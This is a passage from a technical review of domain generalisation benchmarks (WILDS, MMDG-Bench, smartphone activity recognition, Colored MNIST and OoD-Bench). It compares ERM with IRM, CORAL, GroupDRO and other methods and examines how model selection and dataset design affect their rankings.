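Excluding CivilComments, ERM scores higher than its rival in 24 of 25 comparisons. Several of the differences are far too large to be chance. IRM falls more than 20 points behind ERM on RxRx1, where repeated runs of either method differ by about a point or less, and CORAL falls nine points behind on the molecules. The one exception is CORAL's 1.8-point lead on iWildCam, which with three repeats gives a $t$ of about 2.4, short of the 2.78 needed for significance. Camelyon17 is much noisier. Repeats of ERM alone have a standard deviation of 6.4 points there, so its two-point lead over GroupDRO means little. Taken together, though, the results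 show that the rivals do worse than ERM.

CivilComments tests subpopulation shift, and the score is accuracy on the worst demographic group, which is rare in the training data. GroupDRO is designed for this kind of problem and gains 14 points. CORAL and IRM gain about ten, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their own code, which trained those two methods on extra examples from the minority groups, so the penalties that define CORAL and IRM may have contributed nothing.

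Model selection in WILDS differs from DomainBed's. For the datasets that test on unseen domains, the validation set comes from domains used for neither training nor testing, such as a further group of wildlife cameras. Koh and colleagues found that choosing models on this set worked as well as or better than choosing them on new examples from the training domains. DomainBed's own version of this method gave the opposite result, perhaps because WILDS has many more domains and they resemble each other more. Validation on unseen domains did not reveal an advantage for ERM's rivals. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (2021) reports that validation and test scores correlate only weakly on iWildCam, and that minor changes to the training settings raised the ERM baseline considerably, mainly on FMoW.

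Scores published since then suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than the rest of the training setup. The second version of WILDS kept the same labelled data and metrics, so old and new results are comparable. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an unofficial collection of results from various papers, lists 33.3 for a rerun of ERM, 34.6 for the best variant of CORAL, and 41.4 for ERM with a large vision transformer backbone. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 75.2 for a CORAL variant and 92.1 for ERM with targeted augmentation, which means training on copies of the images altered to suit the problem. These entries come from different laboratories and networks, so they cannot be used to rank the algorithms, but they do show that ERM had room to improve by eight points or more on both datasets.

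Tuning may also partly explain why some methods scored far below ERM in WILDS. GOOD, a benchmark for graph data, contains another set of molecules split by scaffold (the core structure of a molecule). GOOD's *Leaderboard* uses enlarged hyperparameter ranges and ten runs per method. When the mix of scaffolds changes, CORAL scores 70.7, IRM 70.2 and ERM 69.6, with standard deviations above two points. The methods are again nearly tied, whereas CORAL scored nine points below ERM on the same kind of shift in WILDS, although the prediction task is different.

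### MMDG-Bench: video, sound and vibration

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, carried the comparison over to models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers three tasks:

- **Action recognition.** EPIC-Kitchens has clips of cooking from three kitchens. HAC has clips of humans, animals and cartoon characters doing things like eating or swimming. Both offer video, audio and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves.
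- **Fault diagnosis.** HUST Motor has vibration and sound recordings of a motor in six states of health. The domains are four speeds of rotation.
- **Sentiment analysis.** The domains are two English-language collections of video clips and a Chinese one, with video, audio and text.

Different choices of inputs and domains give 95 tasks. The model trains on all available domains except the hidden one in 30 of them, and on a single domain in the other 65. The researchers compared ERM with eight methods designed for multimodal data, training 7,402 networks. For each method and dataset, they tried the default hyperparameters and ten random combinations, picked the one that performed best on validation data from the training domains, and averaged its results over three runs.

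Each of the eight specialised methods had eleven attempts in the hyperparameter search, while ERM seems to have had only one. The published list of hyperparameters gives ranges for all eight but none for ERM, because the optimiser and batch size were the same for every method. Dong and colleagues argue that limited tuning handicaps every method alike and so cannot have created the near-tie they report. That is fair, but the extra attempts could have contributed to the specialised methods' leads over ERM.

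Those leads are larger than the paper's summary suggests. Dong and colleagues write that specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" and that ERM frequently matches or beats them. This table shows the best rival to ERM in four of the settings with several training domains. The fifth column gives the score of a reference model trained on the test domain itself. The last column gives the share of the gap between ERM and that model that the best rival closes.

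| Test | ERM | Best rival | Lead | Trained on test domain | Distance covered (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 65.63 | MOOSA, 66.60 | 0.97 | 75.22 | 10% |
| HAC, video and audio | 68.93 | MOOSA, 70.95 | 2.02 | 92.81 | 8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and audio | 59.78 | MBCD, 64.87 | 5.09 | 71.05 | 45% |
| HUST Motor | 69.90 | MOOSA, 78.23 | 8.33 | 99.87 | 28% |

"Marginal" is a good description of the first row but a poor one of the last. ERM also rarely matches the specialised methods. With several training domains, the ten combinations of dataset and inputs give 80 comparisons of average accuracy between ERM and a specialised method, and the specialised method is ahead in 71. Four of ERM's nine wins come from sentiment analysis. The 80 comparisons share test data and the same few ERM models, so they are much weaker evidence than 80 separate experiments. Even so,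 DomainBed's results don't favour the specialised methods this heavily.

Random variation between runs accounts for some of the smaller leads. For HAC with video and audio, Dong and colleagues point out that MOOSA's two-point lead is about as large as the reported standard deviations, 1.6 for ERM and 1.3 for MOOSA. The lead should instead be compared with the standard error of the difference, which is smaller. Each published figure is also the mean of the standard deviations in the three hidden domains, and an average over three domains varies less than that. If the errors in the domains are independent, $t$ is about 2.9, just over the significance threshold, but after allowing for MOOSA being the best of eight, the lead would have to be about 3.6 points. The HAC result is therefore inconclusive. The leads on EPIC-Kitchens and HUST Motor would pass even this stricter test if the noise there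 is similar, and on HUST Motor MOOSA is ahead of ERM by between 6.8 and 9.1 points at each of the four speeds.

The lead on EPIC-Kitchens depends on the backbone, however. Dong and colleagues repeated the video-and-audio experiment for ERM and four of the rivals, using transformer networks instead of convolutional ones. MBCD's lead over ERM shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7, and MOOSA dropped below ERM. On HAC, both MBCD and MOOSA did worse than ERM with the new backbones, and JAT, which trains its features not to reveal the domain, much as DANN does, led by 1.5 points.

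### Changing ranks and a distant ceiling

The ranking of the methods also changes from task to task. MBCD, which randomly hides some of the inputs during training and learns from a running average of its own weights, ranks first on EPIC-Kitchens, both with video and audio and with video and optical flow. It ranks last of the nine methods on motor faults, slightly below ERM, and second to last on sentiment analysis. GMP, which adjusts the training signal that each input receives, is just below ERM on HAC with video and audio but ranks second on motor faults, with a score of 77.47.

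With the original backbones, however, MOOSA and CMRF both have higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten settings with several training domains and all ten with a single one. CMRF aims for solutions where small changes to the network's features do little harm. The margins range from a tenth of a point to eight points. Someone choosing a method for a convolutional network might reasonably prefer either of them to ERM, but this reason for choosing MOOSA doesn't apply to transformers.

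MOOSA also succeeds with a single training domain, where it cannot be learning what several domains have in common. Its extra training tasks, such as reconstructing the features of one input from another and putting shuffled pieces back in order, may simply teach the network to use video and sound better. A gain over ERM on an unseen domain is useful whatever its source, but it is weak evidence that the method has learned to separate stable features from shortcuts.

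On HAC and HUST Motor, the best method is still more than 20 points below the model trained on the test domain. Part of that gap may be impossible to close without data from the domain. Yet CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text from the web, scored 91.1 on HAC without any training on the dataset, so for HAC the necessary information was available in other data. On EPIC-Kitchens, CLIP scored only 33.0. The target-trained model is a weaker reference there, and one of the kitchens has fewer than 2,000 clips to train on.

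Adding training domains helped more than changing the method. With video and audio, ERM's average on EPIC-Kitchens rose from 51.3 when it trained on one kitchen to 59.8 when it trained on two. That gain of 8.5 points compares with 5.1 from replacing ERM with MBCD. On HUST Motor, ERM's average rose from 42.6 with one speed to 69.9 with three. Dong and colleagues attribute the gains to the diversity of the source domains, but extra domains also add training examples, and the benchmark does not separate the effect of diversity from that of more data.

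Damaged inputs changed the ranking again. On HAC, blurring the video lowered every method's score by between 8 and 13 points, and SimMMDG fell from second on clean clips to seventh, behind ERM. SimMMDG separates the information that video and audio share from what is specific to each, but this apparently gave no protection when the video was poor.

### Motion sensors: changing the algorithm, the network and its starting point

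MMDG-Bench includes none of the thirteen rival algorithms in DomainBed, so it changes the algorithms along with the data. Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, kept several of them, including CORAL, GroupDRO and RSC. The algorithms must tell from three seconds of a phone's motion readings whether its owner is sitting, standing, walking, running or using the stairs. The study tested two kinds of shift. The first holds out one of six datasets, so the people, phones and recording methods may all change. The second holds out one of four phone positions on the body, with the same people and phone.

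Napoli and Borin tested every combination of thirteen training objectives (ERM and twelve alternatives), five ways of initialising the network and four versions of its design (the original and three modifications). They did this for four network architectures, in 410,400 training runs. They chose hyperparameters and checkpoints by accuracy on held-out people from the training domains.

None of the twelve alternatives was significantly better than ERM on average under either shift, and several were significantly worse across datasets, even though most had up to ten combinations of settings to choose from and ERM had two. The most competitive alternative, ERM++, was 0.8 points ahead across datasets, which is within the noise. It keeps ERM's objective but changes the training procedure, first training the final layer by itself and later averaging the network's weights over training.

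Initialisation mattered somewhat more. The best initialisation came from TF-C, which pretrains the network without labels to match a signal with its frequency spectrum. Pretraining this way on the training domains added 1.9 points across body positions but little across datasets.

Of the three design modifications, only DDG raised average accuracy across datasets, by 1.4 points. It builds new network filters for each input from a set of learned templates. MixStyle and EFD-Mix, which blend the feature statistics of different examples to imitate new domains, lowered average accuracy by 1.9 and 3.4 points respectively.

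The choice of architecture affected accuracy most. With plain ERM, accuracy across datasets ranged from 63.0% for a transformer designed for motion sensors to 70.8% for a residual network, and accuracy across body positions ranged from 43.8% to 49.0%. The other changes helped the transformer most. DDG and ERM++ together raised its accuracy across datasets by 9.5 points, to 72.5%. The best combination for the residual network added only 2.2 points, reaching 73.0%, so much of the transformer's gain made up for its lower starting accuracy.

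Combinations did better than single changes. Averaged over the four architectures, ERM++ with DDG gained 2.9 points across datasets, and adding a form of pretraining to the pair gave a gain of 4.9 points across body positions. These gains are somewhat inflated, because Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by accuracy on the hidden domains and reported the top ten. Counts over all 260 combinations (13 × 5 × 4) are more reliable. Excluding plain ERM, 49 of the remaining 259 improved on it across datasets, while 229 did across body positions. How useful domain generalisation appears therefore depends heavily on which of these shifts is tested.

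Model selection lost some of the improvement. For the ten best combinations that changed all three components, the checkpoints chosen on training domains gained 2.3 points over plain ERM across datasets and 2.0 across positions. The best checkpoints of the same runs, chosen with labels from the hidden domain, gained 4.3 and 7.6, so selection on training domains recovered 53% and 26% of the possible gain. The higher figures are optimistic because each is the best of about a hundred checkpoints, scored on the same data used to pick it. Unlike on DomainBed's natural images, better selection would apparently still have widened the combinations' lead over ERM, especially across body positions.

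### What recurs outside DomainBed

No method wins consistently on DomainBed's images, and the same is true of data from wildlife cameras, kitchens, motors and phones. The best method changes with the task, the backbone and the kind of shift. Scores are close on DomainBed, but they are not always this close elsewhere. CORAL and IRM fall far behind ERM on some of the WILDS datasets, and MOOSA beats ERM by eight points on motor faults.

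It is harder to say what the large gaps measure. ERM loses accuracy in all these tests, but that alone does not show whether the model relied on a shortcut that stopped working. Whether relying on shortcuts lowers accuracy on the WILDS datasets at all is a separate question. On HUST Motor, nobody has shown which features of the vibration signal, if any, ERM used and MOOSA avoided.

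## Colored MNIST: a test built so that the baseline fails

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST in 2019 to test IRM. The task is to predict a binary label from a picture of a handwritten digit. They added the shortcut themselves, by colouring the digits, so researchers know which shortcut a model can learn, unlike in the motor recordings.

### Building the dataset

The images start as the grey digits of MNIST. Three steps turn them into a domain:

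1. Each image gets a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. A random draw flips 25% of these labels. The result is the final label, which counts as the right answer in both training and testing.
3. The final label sets the colour, red for 1 and green for 0, except that a fixed share of images get the opposite colour. This share is 10% in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% in the test domain.

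A model that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, while the accuracy of a model that uses only colour depends on the domain.

| Domain | Shape alone | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 75% | 90% |
| Second training domain | 75% | 80% |
| Both training domains together | 75% | 85% |
| Test domain | 75% | 10% |

The design depends on the flipped labels, which make shape a less accurate predictor than colour in both training domains. Without them, shape would predict the label perfectly, and a network that had learned to recognise digits would gain nothing from using colour. In the test domain, a model that relies on colour does much worse than random guessing, which is right half the time.

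### Why ERM must prefer colour

A model can also use both features. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the shape points to label 1 and $-1$ if it points to label 0, and let $c$ be the same for colour. The two features make their errors independently, so the best prediction on the pooled training data adds up their evidence as log-odds:

$$f = s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25}+c\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15}\approx 1.10\,s+1.73\,c.$$

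The model predicts label 1 when $f$ is positive. Colour has the larger weight, so it determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree, and the model makes the same decisions as one that uses only colour. Adding shape changes only the predicted probabilities, which lowers the average loss. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is 0.56 for shape alone, 0.42 for colour alone and 0.35 for both. More data or better optimisation would not help ERM here, because the model that minimises its objective scores 85% on new images from the training domains and 10% in the test domain.

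IRMv1 penalises $f$ because its weight on colour is a compromise, too small for the domain where colour is right 90% of the time and too large for the one where it is right 80% of the time. A model that uses shape alone has no such mismatch, so its penalty is zero. However, the penalty on $f$ is only about 0.003 in each domain, because colour's accuracy differs by just ten points between them. Since the shape-only model has a higher loss, it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than $f$ only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ is above about 60.

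Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks ten times with each method and reported these average accuracies:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

ERM does almost as badly at test as the arithmetic predicts. Its training accuracy is above 85%, presumably because the network memorised some of the training images. IRM's accuracy is 17 points lower than ERM's in training but 50 points higher at test, within about six points of the greyscale model's. The greyscale model has an unfair advantage because someone who knew about the shortcut removed it by hand, whereas IRM could rely only on the difference between the two training domains.

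Arjovsky and colleagues point out that a method based on a different idea could in principle do as well as IRM on Colored MNIST. The method would match feature distributions across domains separately for each label, which could work because the mix of digits and the share of each label are the same in every domain. They expect such a method to fail if the mix of digits changes.

### Three hidden domains, one planted failure

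In DomainBed, IRM's 50-point lead on Colored MNIST shrank to 0.5 points with training-domain validation, where ERM averaged 51.5 and IRM 52.0. With oracle selection, the lead was 9.9 points, with ERM averaging 57.8 and IRM 67.7. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's full results include the score for each of the three hidden domains. Here +90% is the domain where colour is right 90% of the time, and −90% is the one where it is wrong 90% of the time.

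| Selection rule | Algorithm | +90% hidden | +80% hidden | −90% hidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Training-domain | IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Oracle | ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| Oracle | IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |

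Only the −90% column repeats the original experiment. When +90% is hidden, the training domains are +80% and −90%, and colour predicts the label correctly in only 45% of the pooled images. When +80% is hidden, it does so in exactly half. Colour is nearly useless for training in both cases, so ERM learns the shape and comes close to the 75% accuracy possible from shape alone. The failure that the dataset was built to cause therefore occurs in only one of the three tests, and a method that fixed it completely would raise the dataset's average by only about 22 points and DomainBed's overall average by about three.

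ARM, which gives its classifier a summary of the current domain, has the best score on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation. It averages 56.2%, with 82.0% on the +90% domain, 76.5% on +80% and only 10.2% on −90%. No model can exceed 75% on new images from shape alone, so ARM must be using colour. It probably infers how colour relates to the label from a batch of test images. That ability may be useful, but the dataset was meant to reward methods that don't depend on colour.

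### How validation cancels the gain

On the −90% domain, ERM and IRM tie because of the way the models are chosen. Let $A$ be a model's accuracy on images whose colour matches the label, and $B$ its accuracy on all other images. Then

$$\text{validation accuracy}=0.85A+0.15B,\qquad \text{test accuracy}=0.10A+0.90B.$$

A model that classifies by colour is right on every image whose colour matches its label ($A=100$) and wrong on the rest ($B=0$), so it scores 85% in validation and 10% at test. A model that classifies by shape has $A=B=75$ and scores 75% on both. The colour model scores ten points higher in training-domain validation, so it will be selected over the shape model for any algorithm whose search produces both.

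IRM's search in DomainBed very likely includes both models that rely on colour and models that don't. Slightly more than half of the random draws of $\lambda$ are above 60, where the penalty can outweigh the benefit of colour, and the rest are below. IRM also has a warm-up period before the penalty takes full effect, so even a run with a large $\lambda$ can contain early checkpoints that rely on colour. The better IRM is at removing the shortcut, the lower the model ranks in training-domain validation. The original experiment has the same conflict, because choosing between its ERM and IRM networks by accuracy on the training domains would have meant choosing ERM.

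Leave-one-domain-out validation does not solve the problem. With −90% hidden, the extra models train on +90% and are scored on +80%, or the other way round, and colour predicts the label in either case. With +90% hidden, the extra models train on +80% or −90% alone, and each learns a colour rule that is mostly wrong in the other domain. These models average about 15% in validation, while a network that has learned nothing gets 50%. This validation method therefore favours settings under which the network learns nothing, which would explain why ERM scores almost exactly 50% on the two easier domains.

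Oracle selection removes the conflict, and IRM then beats ERM by 29.8 points on the −90% domain. Across the whole dataset, IRM leads by 9.9 points, the largest lead any algorithm has over ERM on any DomainBed dataset under any selection rule. The $t$ value for this lead is about 8, against a threshold of 2.78. The correction for 91 comparisons seems unnecessary here because Arjovsky and colleagues had predicted this win.

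It is less certain what IRM learned. Its score of 58.5 on −90% has a standard error of 3.3 and, with only three repeats, is not significantly better than guessing. MMD scores 50.6 there, which is 22 points above ERM but about what guessing would achieve. A network can beat ERM on a reversed domain simply by failing to learn the colour rule. Only a score well above 50 is evidence that it has learned the shape, and the original IRM result of 66.9 is stronger evidence of this than DomainBed's 58.5.

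Another option is a selection rule that does not reward accuracy on the training domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, train a network with two sets of features, one meant to be stable and one meant to hold the shortcuts. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour are independent among images with the same label, so their method, TCRI, penalises dependence between the two sets among such images. They also use validation images from the training domains to select the model with the least dependence. Without using any test labels, they raised the worst of the three domain scores from 10.0 for ERM to 53.0. But the other two scores were 54.7 and 60.1, well below ERM's, so the chosen models had not learned much about shape either.

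A later version of the method did better on average. *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (2024) reports that TCRI averages 59.6 across the three domains, with a worst score of 45.1. With oracle selection, the average is 70.0 and the worst score is 65.7. Good models were evidently available, but the new selection rule still missed many of them.

### Objections to IRM and the replies

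If selection were the only obstacle, IRM should work wherever someone can choose $\lambda$ well. Two theoretical objections suggest otherwise.

Two training domains may be too few for IRM to rule out every shortcut. Suppose the digits in Colored MNIST also had thick or thin borders, and that the border matched the label 80% of the time in the first training domain and 90% in the second, while colour matched it 90% and then 80% of the time. The reliability of each shortcut changes between the domains, but the number of shortcuts pointing to label 1 has exactly the same relation to the label in both, so IRM would not rule it out. A model that used this number, and shape to break ties, would be right 91.5% of the time in training, but only 14.5% of the time at test if both shortcuts were wrong 90% of the time there.

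Two training domains allow only one comparison, which is enough to expose one shortcut but not two. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) makes the general argument. In Salaudeen and Koyejo's summary, IRM can fail to find a shortcut-free predictor unless there are more training domains than shortcut features. Colored MNIST just meets this requirement, with two training domains and one shortcut. A collection of photographs may contain hundreds of shortcuts but come from only three or four sources.

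The original IRM paper has a similar requirement. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, for linear models, invariance across the training domains carries over to all others if the number of sufficiently different training domains is at least

$$d-r+\frac{d}{r},$$

where $d$ is the number of input variables and $r$ the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 100 inputs and 10 dimensions kept, that means 100 domains. They call this pessimistic and reply that two domains are often enough in practice, as in their own experiments. They believe this happens when no representation except the stable one can have the same relation to the label in two different domains. The border example violates that condition, and for real images nobody can check it in advance.

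Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the differences between domains matter more than the number of domains. In one of their models, one more domain than there are shortcut dimensions is enough to identify the stable features, but fewer can suffice if the shortcuts vary in a simple way. Under further assumptions, the data needed grows with the inverse square of the separation between domains, so halving the separation quadruples the number of examples needed. They also describe artificial problems in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature but no efficient algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume.

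The second objection is that IRMv1 checks too little, because its penalty reacts only to a wrongly scaled output. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves asked whether an unstable predictor could pass this check and have a low loss. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) argues that it can, even in simple problems like Colored MNIST.

Such a case can be worked out by hand. Take labels of $+1$ and $-1$, measure squared error, and flip only 10% of the labels instead of 25%. The best predictor that uses shape alone is $0.8\,s$, with an error of 0.36 in every domain. The predictor

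$$f=0.625\,s+0.331\,c$$

depends on colour, yet its IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero in every domain, however often colour is right. Its average error in the two training domains is 0.27, so IRMv1 prefers it to the stable predictor no matter how large $\lambda$ is. In the reversed test domain its error rises to 0.76.

In this example, the predictor still gives shape the larger weight, so it makes the same decisions as it would from shape alone. Only its confidence is wrong, too high in some cases and too low in others. The false solution also disappears once more than about 14.6% of the labels are flipped, so under squared error it does not occur in the standard dataset, where 25% are flipped. In further Colored MNIST experiments, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* found the failure easier to see when colour was the stable feature and the digit was the shortcut. A good result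 on the standard version is therefore weak evidence that IRMv1 would also work with less label noise or a different stable feature.

Later methods try to use fewer domains by imposing stronger conditions, such as the independence condition in TCRI. Some problems need no such method. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) cite a proof that, for bounded features, ERM is sufficient when the shortcut contains no information about the label beyond what the stable features provide. Colored MNIST does not meet this condition, because shape leaves a quarter of the labels unexplained and colour supplies some of the missing information.

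### Changing the training domains

Adding a third training domain can widen the gap between IRM and ERM or remove it. Salaudeen and Koyejo tried two additions, using oracle selection so that the selection rule would not affect the comparison. The table gives accuracy on the hidden −90% domain and the share of pooled training images in which colour matches the label.

| Training domains | Colour right in training (calculated) | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
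|---|---|---|---|---|
| +90%, +80% | 85% | 26.5 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
| +90%, +80%, +70% | 80% | 16.3 | 43.8 | 36.4 |
| +90%, +80%, −80% | 63% | 52.6 | 51.7 | 71.4 |

With the +70% domain added, colour still predicts the label better than shape in the pooled data, so ERM keeps relying on it. IRM's lead on the worst domain grows slightly, to 27.5 points, but its score there is below 50. When any of the other three domains is hidden, IRM does little better than guessing, while ERM scores between 72.8 and 74.7. ERM's average over all four domains is ten points higher than IRM's. A benchmark would therefore rank ERM first by average score but IRM first by worst-domain score, even though IRM apparently learned little about either feature.

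Adding the −80% domain to training removes the built-in reason for ERM to fail. Colour is then right in only 63% of the training images, less often than shape, so an ideal ERM model would follow shape and score 75. The trained ERM networks scored well below that, perhaps because Salaudeen and Koyejo used default settings for the existing algorithms. GroupDRO came close to 75. It minimises the loss on the worst training domain, and a model that relies on colour cannot keep that loss low when colour misleads in one of the domains. When the training domains were only +90% and +80%, relying on colour helped in both, and GroupDRO did no better than ERM.

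Some choices of training domains also make the shortcut impossible for IRM to detect. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured MNIST, with two colours for each label. In one test, the two colours of each label appeared in a ratio of 60 to 40 in the first training domain and 40 to 60 in the second. Another test had four domains, each with a single colour per label. With the original IRM code, IRM never did better than ERM, while a greyscale model "worked perfectly". If the two labels had no colours in common, as the description suggests, each colour matched the same label in every training domain, so the shortcut looked perfectly stable. A tie between IRM and ERM in such a test comes from the choice of training domains, and better tuning of $\lambda$ would not break it.

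### Changing the amount of data

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that the effect on IRM's lead over ERM depended on how accuracy was measured. The lead in out-of-distribution accuracy shrank from three points with 500 images (72.0% against 69.0%) to one point with 2,000 (91.0% against 90.0%). The lead in worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group of images where the model does worst, grew from two points with 1,000 images (62% against 60%) to eight with 5,000 (84% against 76%).

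These numbers can't be compared with the original ones. Zhou and colleagues' greyscale model reached 93.0%, which would be impossible if 25% of the test labels were flipped, so their version must be easier. The trend in worst-group accuracy is also uncertain, because their paper gives the same two scores, 76% and 84%, for 2,000 images in one place and for 5,000 in another.

They also changed how much the relation between colour and label differed between the training domains. With 2,000 images, IRM led ERM in worst-group accuracy by eight points when the difference was large and still by seven (61% against 54%) when there was none. When there is no difference, comparing the domains cannot reveal which feature is the shortcut, and their theory implies that no amount of data would help. Most of IRM's lead in this experiment therefore probably comes from something else. For example, the penalty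 may keep the network from fitting its training data too closely, which would help even if all the images came from one domain.

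## OoD-Bench and NICO++: measuring what kind of shift a dataset contains

Colored MNIST and PACS both test a model on an unseen domain, but in different ways. In Colored MNIST, the test digits have the same two colours as the training digits, but the link between colour and label is reversed. In PACS, a model trained on photos, art and cartoons is tested on sketches, a style absent from its training data. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) call the first kind of change correlation shift and the second diversity shift. They suspect that ERM's rivals look no better than it because most of them help against only one of the two.

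### Two formulas and a toy dataset

Ye and colleagues separate the features that determine the label, such as the shape of an aeroplane, from all other features, such as its colour. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. A value $z$ of the other features belongs to the set $\mathcal S$ if it occurs in only one of the two domains, and to $\mathcal T$ if it occurs in both. Then

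$$D_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Diversity shift adds up the probability of the feature values that only one domain contains. Correlation shift compares how often each label occurs with the feature values that both domains contain. It weights each difference by the square root of the product of the value's probabilities in the two domains, so values that are rare in either domain count little. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

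Suppose the only such feature is colour, red or green, and the two labels are equally common in each domain. If colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images, half the images in each domain are red. Both colours therefore occur in both domains, so $D_{\mathrm{div}}=0$. Each colour contributes $0.5\times(0.8+0.8)=0.8$ to the sum, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}=\tfrac12(0.8+0.8)=0.8$. The table adds three cases in which colour is unrelated to the label.

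| Training images | Test images | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour matches label in 90% | colour matches label in 10% | 0 | 0.8 |
| all red | all green | 1 | 0 |
| all red | half red, half green | 0.25 | 0 |
| 99% red | 99% green | 0 | 0 |

The definitions miss the change in the last row. A network trained almost entirely on red digits may do badly on green ones, but this change counts as neither kind of shift because both colours occur in both domains and neither predicts the label.

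### Estimating the shifts in real images

To find the features that change in real images, Ye and colleagues first train a network to recognise which domain an image comes from. The network also receives the label, because a feature can be equally common in both domains and differ only in how it is paired with the label, as red does in the first toy case. The network reduces each image to eight numbers. Ye and colleagues then estimate how these numbers are distributed in each domain, treat very low densities as zero, and put the results into the formulas.

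| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| NICO: animals and vehicles in various surroundings | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| CelebA: hair colour, with gender as the shortcut | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
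| ImageNet-V2: new photos resembling ImageNet's | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |

Most datasets show one kind of shift and almost none of the other. The four DomainBed datasets of natural images and drawings in the table have little or no measured correlation shift, which would explain why methods designed to avoid shortcuts, such as IRM, gain nothing on them. For PACS, however, the estimate of zero is weak evidence. The estimate counts only feature values that the domains share, and the network separates the PACS styles so well that they share few. A shortcut such as grass behind horses could therefore change between photos and sketches without affecting the estimate. The zero for Office-Home is stronger evidence, because its domains overlap a lot.

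OoD-Bench's estimates of the size of each shift are less reliable than its sorting of datasets by kind of shift. Its estimate of 1.07 for Camelyon17 is above the maximum that Ye and colleagues prove. NICO allows a better check because they built its split. Nearly all training animals are in forests or on grass, nearly all training vehicles are on snow or beaches, and the test set reverses this. If the surroundings are the only shortcut, the formula gives about 0.86 for NICO, 0.75 for Colored MNIST and 0.44 for CelebA. Comparing the domains pair by pair lowers all three values but leaves NICO's the highest. Yet the network's estimate for NICO is the lowest of the three, perhaps because a beach is harder to recognise than a red digit.

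The estimates also depend on the choice of network. With one alternative network, estimates of Colored MNIST's correlation shift ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs of training and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. Estimates of its diversity shift stayed below 0.01 throughout.

### How algorithms rank under each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues compared ERM with fifteen other algorithms on seven of these datasets. They kept DomainBed's 20 random hyperparameter settings and three repeats but used a smaller backbone. They gave an algorithm a point for each dataset on which it beat ERM by more than ERM's standard error, and subtracted a point for each on which it fell short by more than that. The fifteen included VREx, which penalises differences in loss between training domains.

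| Algorithm | Four datasets with diversity shift | Three datasets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| SagNet | +1 | −2 |
| ERM | 0 | 0 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |

No algorithm beats ERM on both groups, and the researchers recommend testing on both. That is sensible, but the evidence that rankings reverse is thin. MMD scores +2 because it beats ERM on three datasets by half a point or less, but it loses by 4.3 points on Terra Incognita, and its average on the four datasets is below ERM's. GroupDRO and VREx score +1 only because of Colored MNIST and do not clearly differ from ERM on CelebA or NICO. Ye and colleagues also used different selection rules for the two groups, with oracle selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA but training-domain validation for PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita.

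OoD-Bench also tested algorithms on ImageNet-V2, where it had estimated a large correlation shift. ERM scored 32.4, CORAL 31.9, SagNet 31.0 and RSC 28.3, roughly the reverse of their order under diversity shift. The test compared ERM with only three other algorithms because most of the rest need several training domains. ImageNet-V2 also has only ten images per class, which makes the estimate of its correlation shift doubtful.

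The mix of datasets can change which algorithm has the higher average. IRM's average over all seven datasets is 4.1 points above ERM's, but without Colored MNIST it is 0.3 points below.

### NICO++ and its two measures

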